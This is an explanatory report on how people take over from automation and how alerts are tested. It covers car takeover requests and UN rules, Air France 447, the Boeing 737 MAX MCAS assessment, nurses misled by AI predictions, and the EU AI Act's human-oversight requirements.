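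Earlier research cited in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a driver may take about ten seconds to respond and another 25 to 30 to regain stable control. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 220 metres before the driver responds and roughly another 600 before the driver regains stable control.

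Experiments often allow less time than that. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), Matsuo and colleagues describe a simulator study that gives drivers four to seven seconds' warning at 60 mph, in which time the car travels about 110 to 190 metres. The study compares lights, vibration and a combination of the two, since a driver with hearing loss may miss a spoken request. Another study they cite found that drivers who can hear react faster to sound and vibration than to a visual signal.

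Several things can make it harder for drivers to take back control in time. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, cite an experiment in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more when lane-keeping failed without warning. Darkness and hidden hazards also leave less time to respond, and an ambiguous scene can cause hesitation. Suppose a car asks the driver to take over on a bend in thin fog. The driver may want to brake first if the fog is the problem, but steering may matter more if the problem is the bend.

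Reaction time is a poor measure of whether a driver has understood the road. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know that a lorry is overtaking on the left. In their experiment, Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down. That is a sensible way to time a response, but a startled driver could meet the same criteria by swerving into the next lane. To find out whether drivers are ready to take over, researchers also have to record where drivers look, what they can report about the traffic, and how well they drive over the following half-minute.

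### The UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157 sets international requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, a form of Level 3 driving. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The UN has been working on a broader regulation for automated driving, so manufacturers have to check which rules apply to a new model.

The regulation requires the system to keep driving after it issues a transition demand. If the driver does nothing, the sequence is as follows.

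| Time from the start of the demand | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears, with a sound, a vibration or both |
| By 4 s | The warning becomes stronger and has to include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop, and turns on its hazard lights |
| About 19 s | A car that was travelling at 130 km/h comes to rest |

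The last row is a calculation that assumes the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre. The car would travel about 520 metres in the 19 seconds this takes. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

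The system also has to check that a driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it finds too few of these signs, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system issues a transition demand.

A driver can end a demand to take control by taking over the steering or the pedals. The system may also hand over control when it detects hands on the wheel, but only if it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. However, a camera can't detect whether someone looking at the road has noticed a lorry.

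### When no request comes

A system can alert a person to take over only if it detects a problem. Wang and colleagues studied silent failures at Level 2, in which the car did not recognise a hazard and so gave no alert.

Forty-eight drivers aged 23 to 42 each faced six failures in a motion simulator. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night.

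The researchers also divided the drivers into four groups by what they saw projected onto the view ahead. One group saw no extra information, another saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line along the car's planned path, and the fourth saw both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing or the green line ran straight through the hazard, so an attentive driver could spot the car's mistake.

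Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures counted in the paper, or about 85 per cent. Six failures for each of the 48 drivers would make 288, so the count leaves out about a quarter. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision. This margin was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night and about a second shorter when the hazard was initially hidden.

The simulator paused as soon as a driver took over and treated the collision as avoided. In a real car at 50 km/h, a driver would have to start braking hard about 0.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. Some of the takeovers counted as successes would probably have ended in crashes on a real road.

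The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. *From Awareness to Intent* describes an indirect effect, in which the displays improved drivers' awareness of the situation and drivers with better awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well have given a higher rating for that reason alone.

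Drivers who saw only the boxes reported better awareness than those who saw both the boxes and the planned path. The two displays with the path raised trust by about 16 and 21 points (ratings ranged from 0 to 91), but more trust is a doubtful benefit when the car is about to crash. With only 12 drivers per display, six by day and six at night, the study could have missed a moderate effect on takeovers. The paper also reports lower awareness at night in its results but higher awareness in its discussion.

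### Naming the trigger and explaining it later

Matsuo and colleagues tested whether better takeover requests could prepare drivers for a failure that comes without a request. Their simulated Level 3 car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or visibility below 40 metres. All 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, read a manual that gave these limits, then drove in one of three groups of 15.

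One group of drivers heard only "Take over! Take over!" A second group also heard the trigger, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The third group heard the same request as the second, followed later by a ten-second explanation of why the car could not handle the situation. The explanation came five seconds after the driver had switched the automation back on, so it did not distract drivers during the takeover.

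Each driver went through 13 practice scenes. Many combined fog with a bend, so that the reason for a takeover request was unclear. The car issued its requests ten seconds before the automation reached its limit. In the fourteenth scene, the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather and issued no request. The automation switched itself off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about a second and a half later.

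| | Request only | With trigger | With trigger and later reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on a test of the car's limits, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Collided, out of 15 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The differences in collisions are unlikely to be due to chance, and the groups did not differ significantly in the workload they reported. The trigger alone improved drivers' test scores but made little difference to what they did in the final scene. The later explanation seems to have taught them to recognise a bend the car couldn't handle.

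The drivers had only just learned that lesson, however. The final bend had the same radius as one they had driven four scenes earlier, also in clear weather, and a road sign showed how sharp it was. The study tested one failure on the same day, with young drivers who had no other task to do. Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers soon forgot what they had learned about a system's limits. It is not yet known whether an older driver who was reading email would recognise the bend six months later.

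Repeating the explanation might help people remember it, but a commuter who hears the same ten-second message about fog every morning will want to turn it off. A designer could play the explanation in full the first few times and again after a long gap.

### Designing the handover

The alert should make the first action obvious. BEA concluded that crews can respond as expected only if the signs of trouble are noticeable and credible, they lead quickly to the right procedure, and nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action. On flight 447, a message such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust" would have met most of those conditions. To meet the last one, the system would also have had to switch off the flight director, whose bars at times indicated a climb. The message could be wrong, as any instruction can.

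In a car, naming the hazard may work better than giving an order. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "take over control". Adding "scan for pedestrians" did not improve on the shorter message. A designer might follow a distinctive sound with two or three words. In other studies that Matsuo and colleagues cite, people preferred that combination to a beep alone but did not respond to it faster.

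If the system can hold a safe state, the operator has time to catch up. Freezing the controls may not be enough, as Flight 447 shows. When the automatic thrust disconnected, the engines stayed at 84 per cent of their rated fan speed because the crew had chosen to slow down slightly a few seconds before. Level flight needed about 95 per cent, so the aircraft would gradually have lost speed even if nobody had touched the controls. The designer has to choose a state that stays safe for as long as the operator is likely to need, and check it against conditions just before the failure as well as in steady running.

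On the ship with the overheating engine, an automatic cooling valve that lost its temperature sensor could stay fully open. The engine would run cool, which is inefficient but safe for an hour or two. But if a pipe were cracked, an open valve would add to the flooding.

The system also needs **a fallback if nobody responds**. *レベル３における RTI のデザイン* (Inagaki, 2018), a column on designing takeover requests, rejects two kinds of handover: announcing that the automation has already stopped, as on flight 447, and switching it off after a fixed countdown whether or not the driver is ready. Both can leave a moving car with nobody in control. Inagaki compared requests by the risk of an accident if the handover failed and by how well people drove afterwards, and favoured a system that hands over only after confirming that the driver has taken control.

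Automation that waits for the driver's confirmation before handing over control must keep working after it issues the request, which is difficult if its sensors have failed. A car can stop in its lane with little more than brakes and a record of where the lane was, but on a fast motorway another vehicle may hit it from behind. Moving to the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car must then detect what is beside and behind it. The fallback therefore needs some sensors, computing and power that do not depend on whatever has failed, which raises the price of every car.

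The operator also needs **a way to silence an alert** that they have understood. On flight 447, the altitude chord was accurate, but it kept competing with the pilots' conversation and then with the stall warning. One illuminated button could silence whichever alert is sounding and leave its message on the screen. The sound should return if the condition gets worse. A takeover request, however, should continue until the driver has taken control or the car has stopped, because a half-asleep driver might silence it and do nothing else.

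Operators also need a way to silence a false alarm, as the crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed found when a stall warning sounded without a stall. But a pilot could then silence a real stall warning by mistake. Requiring both pilots to agree would make that mistake less likely, though it would take a few seconds.

### Should a person be the fallback at all?

If a driver needs ten seconds to respond and another 25 or 30 to drive steadily, a ten-second warning is too short. One view is that a driver who needs this long should not be the fallback. By this view, a car that can't give 40 seconds' warning should be able to stop safely on its own, and if it can't, it should require the driver to keep watching the road.

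The BEA found that the safety case for losing airspeed readings assumed the crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The pilots of flight 447 did neither, because the same surprise disrupted both steps. Two safeguards offer much less protection than they appear to when the same event can defeat both.

More capable automation can make this worse. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* summarises research, including a 2013 meta-analysis, in which automation that did more of the work helped people more when it functioned but left them worse off when it failed. This fits Bainbridge's point about lost practice.

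Defenders of human takeover reply that a person can deal with situations nobody programmed for, as the Qantas crew did when they stopped asking what had failed and started asking what still worked. BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, but they had kept reasonably close to their flight paths, so most seem to have handled the failure acceptably. Judging human takeover only by accidents would leave those flights out, although judging it only by safe landings would overstate its reliability.

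Defenders also argue that preparation can shorten the time people need. Wickens recommends letting operators experience a failure in training before they face a real one, and showing them what the automation is doing and why. Wickens reports that showing this lessened the effects of failures in 12 of 15 studies and worsened them in none. However, in the experiments in which students chose between uncrewed vehicles, fuller explanations did not help them reject bad advice. The results of Matsuo and colleagues support the case for teaching drivers a car's limits, at least over a couple of hours.

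Wickens concedes part of the objection by also suggesting that designers of safety-critical systems avoid very high levels of automation and leave more decisions to people. The operator then stays more involved but gets less help during normal operation. If the automation is usually better than the person, losing that help may lead to more deaths than the occasional bad handover.

A car can usually stop, so its safety should not depend on a driver responding within ten seconds. The takeover request is still useful, because a driver who responds can keep the car from stopping on a motorway. The UN rules broadly follow this approach, but the minimum risk manoeuvre, which the car performs if the driver doesn't respond, has to work in the conditions that caused the request, including thick fog.

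An airliner over the Atlantic can't stop after a failure, so a person or the automation has to keep flying it for hours. Pilots will remain the fallback for faults that the automation can't manage, so they need practice at taking over without warning, which is hard to provide. BEA found that pilots largely knew which failures to expect in the simulator, and it recommended adding surprise to the training.

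## Testing alerts against rare failures

Serious failures are too rare for designers to wait and see how operators respond, so they have to predict the response and test the prediction in advance, usually in a simulator. Boeing did this for a new flight-control function on its 737 MAX airliner, but the pilots in its tests faced only one symptom of the failure. The crews of the two aircraft that later crashed faced that symptom together with several alerts that the tests had left out.

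### One symptom in the simulator

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

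The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer at the wrong time. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they had to pull harder on the control column. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to this movement, whatever its cause.

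The tests therefore never simulated a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which is what triggered MCAS in both accidents. That fault also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column strongly and loudly to warn of a stall. The faulty sensor also makes the speed and altitude readings wrong on one side of the cockpit, which triggers separate alerts that the airspeeds disagree and that the altitudes disagree. The simulator produced none of these alerts, and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include them.

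Boeing also made four assumptions about the pilots, which were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- This would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the trim (the stabilizer's setting).
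- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised in training.

On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating helped determine how reliable the equipment had to be and what procedures and training the pilots would need, so an optimistic prediction about the pilots also lowered the standard for the design.

### What three crews did

Three crews needed the short procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The procedure is to hold the control column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic thrust, flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and adjust the trim by hand.

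| Flight | Response to the stabilizer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several automatic movements before noticing the pattern. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes, the last few only partly. | All 189 people on board died |
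| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Only partly countered the first movement. Then apparently used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and later apparently turned the motor back on. | All 157 people on board died |

The NTSB found that no crew responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew that landed also worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes. Pilots in the simulator had seen signs of only one of the three problems that the real failure seemed to present. On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which suggests the conflicting instruments were taking up some of the crew's attention.

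The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots. It based this on preliminary accident reports and noted that system design, training and previous experience also affect how pilots respond. Nobody knows how these crews would have responded if the stabilizer had moved without other alerts. But the simulator tests could not have revealed a problem with the combination of stabilizer movement and other alerts, because the pilots in those tests never faced both together.

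### The rule and the recommendations

American airworthiness rules already covered situations with multiple alerts. Under 14 CFR 25.1322, a cockpit alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do. The crew must be able to detect and understand the alert easily in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided".

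The FAA's guidance on safety assessments let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure, and it gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but certification still did not require them.

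The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, considering every alert that could accompany an unwanted movement of the flight controls, and then change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem. The FAA should also develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it should set standards for tools that help pilots diagnose a failure, and then require such tools on airliners.

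A diagnostic tool could have helped here because one sensor had caused all the alerts and no cockpit message identified it. The NTSB compared this with the messages on Air France flight 447. It cited a 1996 FAA report that warned that secondary alerts could hide the primary failure.

### What the 737 MAX upgrades change

The FAA certified the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of a 2020 law that tightened the rules on safety assessments and human factors. The FAA had approved the smaller 737-7 on 3 August. It said it had required changes to that model's flight-control software and crew alerts, partly in response to NTSB recommendations (FAA, 2026).

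Certification of the 737-10 also set deadlines for the rest of the fleet. In December 2022, Congress waived a deadline that would have imposed a newer cockpit-alert standard on the 737-7 and 737-10, but required upgrades to MAX aircraft in return, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) reports that from 20 October 2027, the FAA cannot issue a first airworthiness certificate for a new MAX whose design lacks the upgrades, and that from 20 October 2029, nobody may operate a US-registered MAX without them.

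The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* lists two main changes: an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing has to pay for both.

The enhanced system runs five checks on each sensor's behavior. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) gives examples. The sensor's vane should briefly swing to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A bird strike can push the vane to a very high value and cut the current that keeps it free of ice. If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its readings from reaching other systems or replaces them with a default value. The pilots see "AOA FAIL" (AOA stands for angle of attack) and which side has failed.

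This should prevent most of the other alerts from sounding, and it identifies the cause, which neither crew that crashed was told. If a bad reading still gets through, the pilots can pull a switch to stop the stick shaker. Canada's regulator required that switch in 2020 because it believed constant shaking made the aircraft harder to fly safely.

The five checks create a new risk that the software will reject a healthy sensor and remove a stall warning the pilots need, as happened on flight 447. Tests of the new system therefore also need to include healthy sensors in unusual manoeuvres and a real approach to a stall.

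Boeing's test pilots inserted simulated sensor failures during flight, and the software detected them and gave the correct indications. This is a much better test than moving the stabilizer alone, because it starts with the underlying failure. But the pilots knew a failure was coming, so the flights tested the software more than they tested how an ordinary crew would respond to "AOA FAIL" just after take-off.

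### Nurses and misleading predictions

Engineers can at least list possible sensor faults in advance, but an AI system can be wrong with no fault in the equipment. Its error may then sway an operator who would have made the right decision alone.

Michael Rayo, Dane Morey and their colleagues developed Joint Activity Testing to look for this. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes it as one of several related methods from the group. The researchers give people increasingly difficult cases, chosen so that the AI does well on some, poorly on some and in between on others. They then report how people performed at each level of AI performance and without the AI.

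In the group's largest published example, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an account by the researchers, describes four displays:

- the patient's data with no AI;
- the data with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
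- the data with AI annotations that highlighted relevant readings;
- the data with both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient who later had an emergency and low for one who did not. The researchers measured how well participants separated the two groups, and expressed the AI's effect as a percentage of their performance without it.

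Suppose participants working alone rated emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of three points (these averages are invented). When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better, which would move a rating 1.6 to 2.0 points in the right direction. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96 to 120 per cent worse, which would move a rating 2.9 to 3.6 points in the wrong direction. That is enough for an emergency patient to seem about as safe as a typical patient with no emergency.

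Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect in both directions.

The algorithm's misleading predictions pulled participants away from their own correct judgement on some cases that they found easy without it. This is surprising because a designer might have expected people to correct the AI on those cases. The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and the researchers do not attribute this to a lack of effort.

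The percentages describe the extremes, so they do not measure how often a hospital's AI would mislead staff that badly. The participants, about 97 per cent of whom were students, rated records on a screen, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. A nurse at the bedside might notice that the patient looked ill. The researchers also have an interest in the method because they are developing software for it.

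It is unclear how much experience protects people from being misled by AI. According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of chest X-rays, cites mammography research in which inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. In the X-ray study, AI made a large difference to emergency specialists on subtle cases, so it influenced senior staff too. A test should include both experienced and inexperienced operators and report their results separately.

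### Running a more realistic test

Suppose a shipping company wants to test an alarm display that uses AI to group alarms and suggest a cause. For its test case, it chooses the failure in which a cracked seawater pipe set off 20 alarms.

The simulation should begin with the crack and let each alarm sound when its reading crosses the limit. If an instructor simply triggered the high-temperature alarm, most engineers would open the cooling valve and pass, and the test would have the same weakness as Boeing's.

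Before inviting any engineers, the company should run the fault through the real alarm software and list everything that sounds, lights up or changes on a screen. The simulator then has to reproduce all of it at the right times. It should also include the interruptions the fault would cause, such as a call from the bridge asking why the ventilation has stopped.

Some problems will show up without a full test. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend designing each signal with the others in mind, because one can mask another. A display with five alarm sounds has only ten pairs to check by playing them together. The paper offers 14 design rules in all, and practitioners can score a display on each from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied"). A review like this takes few resources and can happen while the design is still easy to change. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024)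 warns that testing with people usually comes late in development, when changes are difficult. But a reviewer's score can't show whether an engineer will notice the bilge alarm during a flood.

The participants should be ordinary watchkeeping engineers, including some who are new to the ship, and they should not know what will happen. The company could invite them to a session on routine operation, get their consent to unexpected events, and introduce the crack after 40 quiet minutes. Some sessions should contain no fault at all, or the engineers will soon tell each other to expect one. Each engineer can be surprised by the crack only once, so repeating the test requires new engineers, which makes it expensive.

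The company also has to write some wrong advice. For the cracked pipe, it might compare these conditions:

| What the AI suggests | What has happened | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pipe leaking. Close the sea valve." | The pipe has cracked | Close the valve |
| "Cooling failure. Start the standby pump." | The pipe has cracked | Reject the advice and close the valve |
| "Pipe leaking. Close the sea valve." | The cooler is clogged and the bilge sensor is faulty | Check the bilge before closing the valve |
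| Nothing, because the AI is off | The pipe has cracked | Find the leak from the alarms and close the valve |

Without the last condition, the company can't tell whether the AI made the engineers better or worse. That condition also shows what will happen when the AI stops working.

### What to measure

The test needs a definition of success before it starts, such as closing the sea valve within ten minutes. For each engineer, the company should record:

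- when they first looked at the bilge alarm, and when they correctly identified the leak;
- their first action, and whether it made the flooding worse;
- how long they took to close the valve, compared with the time available;
- which important alarms they never dealt with;
- how long they took to notice and undo a wrong step.

AI Frontiers argues that no test can find every way a system will fail, so a designer who only fixes the faults that turn up will always leave others. It is more useful to know whether operators can recognise a wrong suggestion and recover from it.

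Researchers should also record how often engineers check the instruments while no alert is sounding, since reliance can change separately from compliance. A short interview afterwards can show whether the engineers understood what had happened. In the drone-monitoring experiment, people often responded in time but could not describe the events well.

The report on the test should give the results for each condition as well as an average. The nurse experiment shows why. Take the midpoints of its two ranges, 60 per cent better and 108 per cent worse, and suppose that nine predictions in ten were as good as the best and one in ten was as bad as the worst. The average effect would be

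0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 = 43 per cent better

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system. If it saw both results, it might still buy the system, but it would know that one patient in ten could have a much worse outcome, and it could try to find out which kinds of patients are affected.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose 60 crews take the test and none fails. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* crews all succeed is

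(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, the chance that 60 crews all succeed is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If all 60 do succeed, the company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of crews gives a good estimate of this limit when there are about 30 or more crews and none fail.

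| Crews tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 crews fails, the highest plausible rate rises to about 8 per cent.

Testing a single scenario against the usual process-plant limit of one failure in ten would take 29 crews with no failures, which is demanding but possible. Testing it against a limit of one in 1,000 would take more than four years in a simulator that tested two crews a day.

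Testing ten crews six times each provides less evidence than testing 60 crews once. After the first fault, a crew is alert for another, and a crew that misunderstands the display once will probably do so again. The figures also apply only to people like those tested and to the fault in the test, so engineers who handled a cracked pipe correctly in all 60 trials might still mishandle a fire.

Small tests are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If half of ordinary crews would have been slow to use the stabilizer procedure with every alert sounding, a test of five crews would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one slow crew. Boeing could have learned that its assumption was doubtful by testing only a few crews.

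Comparing two displays takes more people. If crews fail 20 per cent of the time with one display and 5 per cent with the other, the company needs about 75 crews on each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring response times often takes fewer crews, because each crew contributes a measurement instead of a pass or fail. A display that leaves most crews with 30 seconds to spare is worrying even if no crew has failed.

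With an AI system, the company can also measure the model's errors and people's responses to them separately. It can run the model alone on thousands of old records to find out how often it is badly wrong, and then test what people do in those cases. If the model misleads on one emergency in 200, and 12 of 40 nurses fail to notice when it does, the combined failure rate would be 0.5 per cent × 30 per cent, or 0.15 per cent. A test of 40 nurses could not measure a rate that low directly.

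That estimate depends on the test cases being typical of the model's errors. Because the test included only 40 nurses, the true share who fail to notice could also be from 17 to 47 per cent, which would put the combined rate between about 0.08 and 0.23 per cent. Testers also can't tell from the old records what the model will do with a kind of patient it has never processed.

### Simulators and incident records

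A simulator lets a designer repeat a dangerous failure safely, change one alert at a time and record what the crew does, but it reproduces only what someone has programmed. Boeing left the other alerts out of its tests to isolate pilots' response to the stabilizer. Like the Air France exercise that produced no warning messages, those tests gave pilots an easier problem than they faced in the aircraft.

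People also behave differently when they know they are in a test. They expect something to go wrong, they are usually rested, and nobody will die if they make a mistake. A crew that fails in a simulator would probably struggle in flight too, but a crew that succeeds might do worse on an ordinary flight.

Incident records show how people responded to real dangers they didn't expect. For example, the aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had malfunctioned on its previous flight. After landing, the captain of that earlier flight told an engineer about alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and about a warning light for another system that used the same data. The captain's report and the flight recorder's data together would have shown almost the whole failure, including the crew's delay in finding the right procedure.

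Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s for every case of angle-of-attack sensor failure. They concluded that at least one of the five new checks would have caught each failure. This is stronger evidence than a few staged failures, because real sensors fail in ways that engineers may not think of.

Boeing's account does not include the number of failures it found or how often the checks would have rejected a healthy sensor. The rate of false rejections matters at least as much for the pilots. If the checks wrongly rejected a sensor on one flight in 100,000, three million flights would produce 30 false "AOA FAIL" alerts. This rate could be calculated from the same records, since nearly all of them come from flights with working sensors.

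Flight records also can't show how pilots would respond to an alert that did not exist at the time. Designers can use the records to choose realistic faults and measure how well the software detects them, then test crews on those faults in a simulator. After a new alert enters service, incident reports should include cases in which the crew recovered, since these show how the alert performed when nothing else went wrong.

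### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require suppliers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design for this kind of supervision. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. Aircraft, cars and ships' equipment remain mainly under their own sectors' rules.

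Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
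- intervene or stop it safely.

The EU has postponed the requirements for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the changes on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight duties themselves have not changed for standalone systems.

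AI Frontiers objects that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how an AI changes the judgement of the person overseeing it. This is partly unfair, because Article 14 explicitly names automation bias. But people can know about a bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 does not require testing how operators respond to wrong advice. A supplier could provide a clear manual, a warning about overreliance and a stop button, and still not know whether a nurse would press it. Lawmakers may have left the method open because tests with people are slow and expensive. A single required test might also suit a hospital but not a power station.

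Since September 2024, wards at a hospital in western Romania have used an AI system that scores patients for signs of deterioration and sends alerts to the nurses' station. According to *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, the Act will probably class the system as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, so the delayed date of August 2028 should apply. The hospital already treats the system as high-risk and has its own procedure for using it. A hospital in this position can ask its supplier before 2028 how nurses performed when the predictions were wrong.
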